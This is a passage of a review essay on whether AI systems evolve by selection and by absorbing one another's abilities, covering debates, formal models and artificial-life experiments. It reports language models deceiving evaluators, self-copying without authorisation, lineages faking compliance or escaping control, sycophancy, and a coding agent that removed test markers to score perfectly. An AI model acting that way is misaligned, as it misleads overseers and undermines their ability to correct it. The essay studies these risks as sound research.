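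Boudry answers that AI development resembles farming with many farmers. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, some of them unconscious, without a central programme. Different breeders also select for different traits, so he thinks they are less likely to produce a single selfish type. He argues that harm from a criminal's AI would come from the criminal's intentions, much as harm from cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive.

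Boudry is right that people are still choosing in these cases, but when thousands of people each make a small choice, it may be that none of them chose the overall direction. Darwin placed unconscious selection between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and much of the AI market may fall into that middle category. The absorption argument's selection condition, which contrasts competition with human choice, would then hold to some degree rather than fully or not at all.

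The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that language models already deceive people, which makes it harder to select safe ones. Boudry attributes most of this behaviour to models continuing the kind of story they are given, so a model given a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. He argues that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas developers train against deception when they discover it.

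Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say in their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training. This is a good answer about the danger, but it does not show that selection is producing the deception. They also argue that breeding can fail even when people control it. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it mainly by its behaviour, and rare failures are hard to catch that way. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

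The reply cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation, as evidence that the danger is near. Müller and colleagues say that this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Such a transition would also require the copies to survive without human support and pass on useful differences.

Their case for immediate regulation relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective steps against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. This reasoning can justify regulation even if an ecosystem scenario is unlikely, so it is not evidence for the scenario.

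The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry supports measures against self-replicating AI and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. Müller and colleagues do not claim that AI is already evolving outside human control.

Rana and Singh propose a way to find out when it begins to. They would have regulators assess five properties of a system:

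- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging
- whether anything selects among the variants, including benchmarks, markets and survival
- whether it has access to tools such as web browsers and cloud computers

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records of their adapters, merges, tools and memories. These records could provide direct evidence of absorption by showing when a system acquired a part and whether its successors kept it. Rana and Singh count human-made benchmarks as a selection pressure alongside survival, so regulators could use their assessment without first deciding who counts as a breeder. They call for measurable thresholds but do not say how much copying or variation would be too much.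 Most of the rules they suggest are bans or required safeguards, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computers by themselves.

Of the five conditions, only selection clearly divides the two sides. Hendrycks expects competition to take over from human choice, Boudry and Friederich say people still do the selecting, and Müller and colleagues think the balance could shift soon. All expect AI systems or their developers to borrow from one another, and none disputes that later versions can inherit the results. They pay much less attention to gain, and none measures how often a borrowed part does more harm than good.

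### Useful and submissive AI

Selection for usefulness could make AI submissive instead of selfish. Boudry says that companies, regulators and customers push AI to be obedient and helpful, to the point that it becomes sycophantic. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Organisms have such a drive because natural selection eliminated those that failed to survive and reproduce.

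Hendrycks also expects sycophancy but regards it as a harmful trait that selection could favour. For example, a model might praise every business plan it sees. Users who enjoy the praise renew their subscriptions, and some of them lose their savings. The model acts submissively, but it spreads at its users' expense, so it is selfish by Hendrycks's definition. Boudry rejects that label because he thinks it adds nothing when a company's pursuit of profit already explains the harm, just as nobody needs to say that poodle genes manipulate people into finding poodles cute.

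Selection for usefulness favors what customers notice and like, so it discourages open defiance but can leave hidden faults in place. Heylighen's argument also applies better to present-day models than to feral ones, which would have to keep themselves running. If organisms acquired their drive to survive because natural selection eliminated those without it, feral AI systems might acquire one in the same way.

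Whether AI becomes submissive makes little difference to the absorption argument. A developer who wants the most useful model has a strong reason to add abilities from other models, and an obedient model can receive them as easily as a selfish one. Abilities would then accumulate in a breeder scenario, in which people choose what the models absorb.

### Winning without changing values

Hendrycks expects competition to change what AI systems value as well as how they act. He argues that once they can edit their own values, systems that care only about their own fitness will outcompete the rest. He calls this outcome "fitness convergence".

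Other values could slow an agent's growth. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn the same return on them. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2% each round on building hospitals. After 50 rounds, the second agent has about 36% as much as the first (0.98^50).

However, an agent that cares about hospitals can do the same calculation, reinvest everything while the competition lasts, and build the hospitals afterwards. Until then it will act exactly like an agent that cares only about growth, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

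Hendrycks himself makes a similar distinction between conduct and motives. He notes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people can behave well whenever they risk punishment. By the same reasoning, agents with kinder aims can compete hard for strategic reasons.

Competing first and acting on one's values later works only for some values. An agent that wants to build hospitals can postpone building them, but an agent that refuses to deceive anyone would break that principle by deceiving its rivals now, even if it planned to be honest later. Waiting also achieves nothing if the competition never ends. An agent that absorbs parts of other systems in the meantime may also take in their aims, and may no longer want hospitals by the time it is free to build them.

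Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AI would leave its development to blind trial and error when it could plan its own improvements. In their view, intelligent choice would still direct the changes even after people had lost control. But an agent that plans its own future does not control its rivals' plans, and some plans will fail. Moravec's Exes redesign themselves and still face selection, because none of them can foresee everything.

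The better such agents could predict what works, the less they would need selection to find good designs. They would also have less reason to wait for a rival's defeat, since they could try to copy a better method as soon as they saw the rival using it.

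## Mathematical models of evolving AI systems

Hendrycks argued without a formal model that natural selection would favour selfish AI. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that the claim needed one. Cowen wrote that biology and economics are full of such models, and that building one might reveal ways out of the danger. Cowen wanted any model to include people's tendency, at least in the early days, to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Cowen also wanted it to include people's ability to make contracts that reward AI systems for good work, as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in systems that shirk.

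Three papers from 2026 supply much of the missing mathematics. They model selection among lineages of AI systems, but none includes the transfer of an ability from one lineage to another. They are therefore relevant to the absorption argument's selection and inheritance conditions, but hardly at all to its transfer condition.

### Descendants by design

In the standard biological model, each type of organism has a fitness, and mutation turns some of its offspring into other types. Without mutation, average fitness never falls. Fisher showed that the gain in average fitness in one generation equals the variance in fitness divided by that average. For example, if half a population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.2, the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.109.

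Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI system that designs its own successor may produce something very unlike itself, and its descendants will almost never return to an earlier design. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, therefore replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs that keeps branching and never loops back. Program m proposes program n as its successor with probability Q_nm. People do not control these probabilities. They do control fitness, f_m, which Harris defines as the amount of computing power they allocate to m's descendants. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

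y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t).

For example, if one unit of a program has fitness 3 and proposes design X two-thirds of the time and design Y otherwise, the next generation will contain two units of X and one of Y. This is a breeder scenario because people allocate the computing power, and it is compatible with the first of Cowen's two facts.

Even with people in charge, fitness does not necessarily rise. A program might propose only worse successors, and those might propose worse ones still, leaving people with nothing better to run. A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor (a geometric mean) by which all its descendants together multiply in each generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and its descendants all have fitness 1.1, while program B has fitness 1 and its descendants all have fitness 1.2. B's lineage is a third the size of A's after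 one generation but overtakes it 13 generations later.

Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects the best line of descent open to it. But Harris notes that the model's tree of descent rules out recombination, merging of code and partial reuse of earlier systems. The theorem would not cover a lineage that could borrow from another branch, and such a lineage might reach designs that its ancestors could never have led to.

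Harris needs two further assumptions to guarantee improvement. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a minimum probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve progress when other descendants turn out worse. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to the highest value within reach, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. Average fitness can keep swinging up and down forever if the model only requires a fraction η of each program's successors to be at least as fit as their parent. Developers who save old weights already do something like locking. But a program's fitness never changes in the model, and people may stop wanting what an old AI system does well.

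A program's fitness can also differ from its usefulness. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the earlier assumptions hold, selection pushes both to their maximum. For example, if two programs each receive 8 units of computing power for useful work and one gets another 2 through deception, the deceptive program's lineage grows 25% faster. After ten generations, it is about nine times as large as the honest one.

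That result depends on deception increasing a program's fitness. If evaluators usually caught a program deceiving them and cut its computing power, deception would reduce its fitness and selection would work against it. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tasks, but they would gain nothing from fooling people.

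### Selection, learning and search

In Harris's model, a program's fitness and its ways of designing successors are fixed, so a lineage does not learn from experience. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how much faster a population adapts when it can learn. Each individual in their model chooses between two actions. In each generation, the environment determines which action succeeds for the whole population, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the fraction of its members choosing an action, f, equals the probability, p, that the action succeeds.

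Any other value of f costs the lineage growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss per generation its growth regret:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has f = 0.60. The rest belong to a lineage with f = 0.40, for which R is 0.081, so it grows about 8% more slowly per generation. Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population could adapt.

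| Mechanism | Rule for the lagging lineage | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations until 1% of the regret remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | f stays the same | 2R = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | f moves a fraction λ of the way to p | −2 ln(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | search first closes a fraction ρU of the gap, then f moves as in the Lamarckian case | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

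Under the Darwinian rule, the population adapts only because the better lineage outgrows the other. Under the Lamarckian rule, members of the lagging lineage learn and pass on what they learned. In the example λ is 0.1, so f goes from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438. In equation form,

f(t + 1) = f(t) + λ(p − f(t)).

Under the agent-directed rule, the lineage also generates variants of itself in each generation, an outside evaluator picks the best, and learning starts from that one. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ, which is 0.5 here. U is the best of the random draws, each between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks as follows:

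p − f(t + 1) = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU)(p − f(t)).

G in the table is the average gain from search, the expected value of −ln(1 − ρU). The time of 6.2 generations is for one variant per generation. It falls to 4.1 with five variants and 3.9 with ten, so extra search soon adds little when no variant can close more than half the gap.

In the long run, Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution reduce the remaining regret at similar rates, about 15% and 19% per generation. Darwinian evolution takes far longer overall mainly because the better lineage starts so rare. With a growth advantage of 0.081, that lineage needs about 114 generations on average to become as common as the other lineage (ln 9,999 ÷ 0.081). Slow learning can reverse the ranking. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations.

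Neither of the faster mechanisms involves absorption or defeat. The lagging lineage learns from the environment, not from its rival, and would adapt even without a rival. As it catches up, the two lineages behave more alike, so selection between them weakens.

Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. In the model, by contrast, only the best variant survives, and any partial success in the others is lost.

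The speed of the agent-directed rule also depends on the evaluator having the right target. If the target is wrong, the lineage still converges on it, and more search only gets it there sooner. Suppose the evaluator in the example scores 0.55 highest when the best value is 0.60. The lagging lineage soon settles at 0.55, where it appears optimal by the evaluator's measure. Its true disadvantage is only 0.005 per generation, so the rare lineage with the correct behaviour would need about 1,800 generations to become as common as the lagging one.

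Unlike learning, defeat can eventually correct an error that the evaluator never detects, because selection depends on actual reproduction. This works only if a lineage without the error exists.

Harris advises relying on automated tests, but these can also have the wrong target. Lo and Zhao point to a coding agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. The agent was rewarded for hiding the fault even though no human judged the result.

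### When selection favours helping people

Cowen expected AI systems to evolve to please people, at least for a time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when that would happen. Their AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate itself. In most generations, therefore, an instance that helps people leaves fewer successors.

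However, each generation has a probability p of a shock, such as a failure in shared weights or infrastructure, that hits a whole lineage at once. People then restore some of the damaged instances. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target aligned instances.

If people help both kinds equally (s = 0.5), selection never favours alignment, because any benefit AI gets from a healthier human population also goes to lineages that contributed nothing. If people also reward instances in normal times, selection favours full alignment once (2s − 1)B ≥ c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output. For example, with a cost of 10% (c = 0.1) and 90% accuracy (s = 0.9), the reward must be at least 12.5% of normal output.

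Without such rewards, alignment can still pay as insurance. A completely self-directed lineage grows faster in good times but may lose everything in a shock. The share of aligned behaviour that maximises long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

where h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself relative to people's capacity to restore it. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to manage without people.

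If shocks occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces fitness by 10%, the aligned share is 20% when people target their help perfectly and lineages cannot restore themselves. The share falls to about 10% when a lineage's capacity to restore itself is a tenth of people's capacity to restore it, and to zero at roughly a fifth. Even if lineages cannot restore themselves, no alignment evolves unless people direct their help with more than about 86% accuracy.

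Cowen's first fact is therefore not enough by itself. People must tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, and the systems must keep needing people. Lo and Zhao show how each condition could fail. Lineages may invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking AI behaviour takes effort but benefits everyone, so people who leave it to others may do better than those who do it.

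Partial alignment may not be enough for people to survive. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao assumed that people's capacity to restore AI grew with their population and that self-directed AI harmed them. They ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52% of them, alignment reached the level needed for lasting human growth within ten human generations. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved.

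The model represents Cowen's second fact, that people can set terms for AI systems, as a penalty on systems that people judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao let lineages comply, ignore the rules, fake compliance or escape human control. In their example, complying reduces a lineage's growth by 10%, faking it by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. Real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's successors. Below that range, lineages do better by ignoring the rules. Above it, mistaken penalties hurt compliant systems so badly that faking works better, so harsher enforcement can produce the deception that Harris warns about.

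Alignment that depends on penalties can also disappear quickly when the penalties end. Suppose aligned systems reproduce 5% less per generation than self-directed ones, and people stop favouring them. If AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the aligned lineage shrinks in that time to about 8% of its former size relative to the self-directed one (0.95^50).

### Spreading an ability without defeat

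Lo and Zhao list distillation as one way model lineages replicate, but neither of their models includes a way for one lineage to acquire another's behaviour. An illustration with invented numbers shows that this omission could matter a great deal.

Suppose 1% of a population of AI systems has a useful ability, and lineages with it grow 10% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of systems with the ability to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. To reach 99 to 1, it must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which takes

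ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.1 = 9.19 ÷ 0.0953 ≈ 96 generations.

By then, the lineages that lacked the ability have shrunk from 99% of the population to 1%.

Now suppose that all lineages grow equally fast, but 20% of the systems without the ability copy it in each generation. The share without it starts at 99% and falls by a fifth each time, so it reaches 1% when 0.99 × 0.8^t = 0.01. This takes

ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.8 = 4.60 ÷ 0.223 ≈ 21 generations.

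The ability has spread just as far, and no lineage has died or even lost ground.

Copying is not always so much faster. If only 5% of systems copied the ability each generation, it would take about 90 generations to spread. The example also assumes that any system can find the ability, however rare it is. If instead 20% of systems met a random member of the population each generation, and could copy the ability only if that member had it, the spread would take 46 generations. Under any of these assumptions, the ability spreads without any system being defeated, so its spread cannot show that winners have been eliminating losers.

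Some models do include this kind of transfer. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, describe simple robots that compare scores when they meet. One becomes the teacher, and the other replaces its own policy, the settings that govern its behaviour, with the teacher's. Robot i teaches robot n with probability

½(1 + tanh[α(R_i − R_n)]),

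where R is a robot's score and α sets how strongly the scores matter. With α = 1 and a lead of one point, the better robot teaches 88% of the time. Small random changes keep the policies varied, and the population improves although no robot dies.

Jung and colleagues connect their equations with the Moran model, a standard model in biology in which one individual dies and a copy of another takes its place. The link makes sense because overwriting a robot's policy changes the mix of policies in the same way as killing the robot and replacing it with a copy of its teacher.

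Imitation can spread something other than an AI system's own abilities. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users run AI assistants, and the less successful users imitate the choices of the more successful. A popular model gains users in this way, but no model acquires anything from another. Other work considers only inheritance from a parent. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which standard equations from biology apply to model lineages. One condition is that each new lineage inherits its parent's way of representing information, apart from mutations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats further training from a parent model as inheritance and selects models by their benchmark scores.

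Copying also requires something worth copying. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) includes models that learn from text written by other models, and relates this to Rogers' paradox, in which copying can leave a population no better off on average even though it is easier than learning independently. Copiers save effort but end up with outdated knowledge when conditions change. They can avoid this problem by checking what they copy and learning for themselves when it fails.

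Even when robots teach one another, ability passes from winner to loser, not from loser to winner as the absorption argument describes. The lower-scoring robot replaces its own policy with the higher-scoring robot's. If one robot is good at steering and another at saving power, copying a whole policy cannot produce a robot that is good at both. The Fisher–Muller effect requires systems to combine parts from different lineages. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) includes such combination, because it treats model merging as a form of recombination.

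## Experiments with competing computer programs

Researchers have made small computer programs compete for memory and processor time since the 1950s. In some of these experiments, code moves from one program to another, but rarely because one has defeated the other.

### Numbers that multiply only in company

Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, ran the first known experiments in simulated evolution, according to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026). He used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On the night of 3 March 1953, he filled its memory with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of cards, as George Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe*.

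Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a number. In each generation, a number copies itself to the cell that many places away, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. For example, a 3 in cell 10 puts a 3 in cell 13. A number on its own makes only one copy per generation, so it moves along the row without multiplying. But if cell 13 already holds a 1, the 3 makes a second copy one place to the right of where it started, in cell 11. When two numbers land on the same cell, another rule turns them into a different number or removes both.

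The numbers soon formed groups that reproduced together. In one group, the pattern 5, 3, 1, 3, blank, 3, 1, blank repeated along the row. Some groups repaired themselves after damage, and others were parasites that could reproduce only near a host. Groups also exchanged numbers, so that offspring combined parts of both parents, although Barricelli had not programmed this exchange.

Barricelli's *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, which appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English in 2026, argues that mutation and survival of the fittest cannot by themselves start evolution like that of living things. Barricelli thought that symbiosis between genes was also needed. One advantage of symbiosis is that it allows more variety, since a single element with two possible states has only two forms, while a group of ten has 1,024. The rules of his experiment made partners necessary for multiplying,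 so it could not show that evolution needs them in general. Evolution gradually stopped when the same collision rule applied everywhere, and lasted longer when different patches had different rules.

In later experiments, two groups of numbers competing for the same place played a game called TacTix, using strategies encoded in the numbers. The winner reproduced there but did not acquire the loser's strategy. Over many generations, the groups played better.

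### Borrowed code and captured processors

The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described a world called Tierra, whose programs could run one another's code. Ray wrote a single self-copying program of 80 instructions and put it in a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. The programs took turns running, each on its own simulated processor. When memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper killed programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made errors could be killed sooner. Random changes to the code made the programs vary. Nobody scored the programs, so Tierra was closer to an ecosystem scenario than to a breeder scenario, although Ray had designed the whole environment.

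Ray describes a succession of new types:

| Type | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Runs a neighbour's code and can persist alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Runs its own code and captures the processors of parasites |
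| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program beside it |
| Cheater | 27 | Captures control as it passes between two social programs |

The parasite could arise from a change to a single bit. The ancestor found its copying code by searching for a short pattern of instructions, and it used another pattern to find its own end. The change turned the first pattern into the second, so the mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying code out of its offspring. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but not from running one another's code, so when a 45-instruction parasite searched for the missing pattern, it could find the copying code in a neighbour and run it there. The host lost nothing directly, but it now had a faster competitor. If hosts became scarce, the parasites could not reproduce and died off, and the hosts recovered.

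The parasite used a rival's ability without acquiring it, so its offspring needed hosts too. This is at most a borderline case of absorption.

Hyperparasites exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction this way. They took processor time from their defeated rivals rather than capabilities, like a company that buys a bankrupt competitor's machines and deletes its model.

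Ray found that some parasites made inaccurate copies and permanently moved pieces of code between programs, enough to keep evolution going with mutation switched off. He had not worked out the mechanism, but thought the parasites probably could not distinguish living, dead and half-built programs. When the reaper killed a program, it left the instructions in memory, so a survivor could end up with a defeated program's code. Defeat was not required, because a survivor could just as well end up with code from a living program.

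The second parasite may be an example. It descended from the first in one step, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one. Fourteen other parasites of the same length could not invade the resistant hosts, so its success depended on more than its length. If the seven instructions came from another program, all five conditions of the absorption argument would hold for that step.

Selection in Tierra also favored programs that shed code. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Programs could therefore win the competition without accumulating abilities.

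### Whether self-copying requires combination

Ray began with a program that could already copy itself, while Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues used random code to see whether self-copying would appear (*Computational Life*, 2024). Their "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, written in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined random pairs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and split it again. Programs could rewrite themselves and their partners. The experiment did not score the programs, and their number never changed.

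Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. A self-copier spreads by writing itself over its partner:

S + F → 2S,

where S is the self-copier and F, for "food", is any other program. The victim contributes its 64 bytes of space, and its code disappears. This resembles a fox eating a hare more than a bacterium taking up genes.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified and copied parts of one another. Self-copiers took over about as often without random mutation. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 short runs of 128 rounds, so few soups can have contained a successful self-copier from the start. The researchers also tagged every byte with its origin and traced one self-copier to pieces from several programs. According to MindBlog (2026), Agüera y Arcas has since argued that mergers of small replicating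 entities drive evolutionary innovation more than random mutation and selection do.

A later experiment weakened the evidence from the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a team that included Agüera y Arcas, built a detector that recognises a self-copier when it first appears instead of waiting for it to take over. They then compared the soup with programs made entirely at random:

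| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The last two mixtures depend on people knowing which bytes are useful. For example, the value 64 helps a program line up its copying with the start of its partner. Even so, the results show that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. Much of its advantage over uniformly random bytes may come from filling the soup with a better mixture of instructions.

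Generating whole programs from scratch changes far more code than the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only one byte in 200 at each step. With the best mixture, this took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed.

They also blocked the soup from joining pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed copying, but they no longer took over. Joining pieces therefore mattered for how self-copiers spread rather than for how they first arose. Knierim and colleagues still believe recombination is powerful in biology, but no longer consider the soup a good model of it.

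### An arms race against past champions

In Tierra and the soup, new code came from random changes and copying errors. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to write new code and made the resulting programs fight. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use the image for species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

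The programs play Core War, a game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and a warrior loses when it has crashed completely. Some warriors "bomb" the memory with instructions that crash any program that runs them. Others scan for opponents before attacking, and some scatter copies of themselves to be harder to kill.

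Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior and searches for a second that beats it. The third must do well in a battle with both of them, the fourth in a battle with all three, and so on. Within a round, the search works as follows:

1. A grid stores warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, with only the best warrior in each square.
2. The search picks a stored warrior at random, and the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites it to try to improve it.
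3. The new warrior fights the earlier champions. It enters the grid if its square is empty or if it outscores the warrior already there.

Keeping different kinds of warrior helps because a weak one may lead to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

A warrior's score in a battle with N warriors and T time steps is

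F_i = Σ_t (N/T) × A_i(t) / Σ_j A_j(t),

where A_i(t) is 1 if warrior i is still running at step t and 0 if it is not. In a two-warrior battle, if one crashes halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Warriors therefore benefit both from surviving and from eliminating others early.

Kumar and colleagues first ran the search for a single round, evolving a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average, and sets of eight together beat 22.1%. The evolved specialists together beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%, counting a human warrior if at least one specialist succeeded against it. A single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Absorption could in principle close that gap by putting many specialists' skills into one warrior, but the experiment did not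 combine them.

The arms race produced more versatile warriors without combining specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran the arms race 96 times from different human-written starting points and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. On average, later champions beat or tied more of these 317. One especially good warrior beat 80.13% of them and beat or tied 84.54%.

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against the same opponents, although their code did not become more similar. The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by pooling many runs. It still matters for the absorption argument because the runs did not exchange code. Two AI systems may likewise develop similar abilities by facing similar demands, without either taking anything from the other.

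In the arms race, each round's search started with all the earlier champions in its grid, so the new champion could be an edited copy of a warrior it had beaten. The language model rewrote only one warrior at a time and never combined two. Code therefore passed only from parent to offspring, and a champion that had already won gained no code from the warriors it had defeated.

One champion combined self-copying with bombing. This did not require merging two rivals, because the language model could modify a single parent by adding a strategy from its training data or from the Core War manual in its prompt. Warriors also overwrite one another's code during battles, but the search saves the code they started with. Their offspring therefore don't inherit those changes, just as a sea slug's offspring don't inherit the chloroplasts it takes from algae.

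Defeated champions were useful mainly as opponents. If each new warrior faces only the latest champion, the search can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Testing new warriors against all previous champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. Progress therefore depended partly on preserving the losers, and a market that erased failed systems would lose that benefit.

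In Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues set the scoring rule, and their search selected which warriors to keep. The warriors did not control their own reproduction, so this was a breeder scenario, even though the opponents kept changing.

### Why code moves so easily

Programs in these experiments can very easily access and reuse one another's code. The programs are tiny: Core War warriors had at most 100 instructions, and programs in the soup had 64 bytes. Within each experiment, every program uses the same instruction set, so a piece of code often works elsewhere without translation. Even in Tierra, the most protected of these environments, any program could read and run its neighbours' code.

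Ray had to design some of this compatibility into Tierra. He considered ordinary machine code too brittle to evolve, because almost any mutation or recombination breaks it. He therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions and had its programs find code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. Pattern matching let a parasite use the copying code of a host it had never encountered.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, but found no self-copiers in random soups of it, even after billions of runs. When the researchers inserted a self-copier by hand, it spread, so copying was possible in the language but unlikely to arise by chance. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, but no self-copiers arose in that variant either.

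A large AI model is much harder to borrow from than any of these programs, because its weights may be secret and its skills have no labels that another model could search for.

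## Combining the weights of different models

Model merging doesn't require engineers to find where a skill is stored inside a model. They combine all the weights, position by position, and then test whether the merged model has kept the skills. They need a copy of every model's weights, so they can merge a rival's model only if its developer has published, sold or leaked them.

### Adding up what each model learned

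Merging is simplest when the models descend from one base model. Suppose three teams download the same base and train their copies further, a step called fine-tuning. One team trains on Japanese, one on maths and one on programming. The copies started out identical, so a weight in a given position still does much the same job in each. An engineer can subtract the base model's weights from each copy's weights to find what the training changed, then add a mixture of the changes back to the base:

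merged weights = base weights + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + … + change N).

Setting λ to 1/N gives the same result as averaging the models.

Averaging weakens any change that only one model has. If the maths training raised a weight by 0.6 and the other two teams' training did not change it, the average raises it by 0.2. With N models, it would rise by 0.6/N. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes this dilution in agents that share a base model but specialise in coding, using tools and remembering long texts. Multiplying every change by N would restore the maths change, but it would also make changes that all the models share N times too large. A network's behaviour is also not proportional to its weights, so a third of a change may produce much less than a third of a skill.

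Models can also pull a weight in opposite directions, so that their changes nearly cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a way to handle both problems:

1. Trim: in each model, keep the largest 20% of the changes and reset the other weights to their base values.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining increases and the remaining decreases, and choose the direction with the larger total.
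3. Merge: average only the changes in the chosen direction, ignoring zeros.

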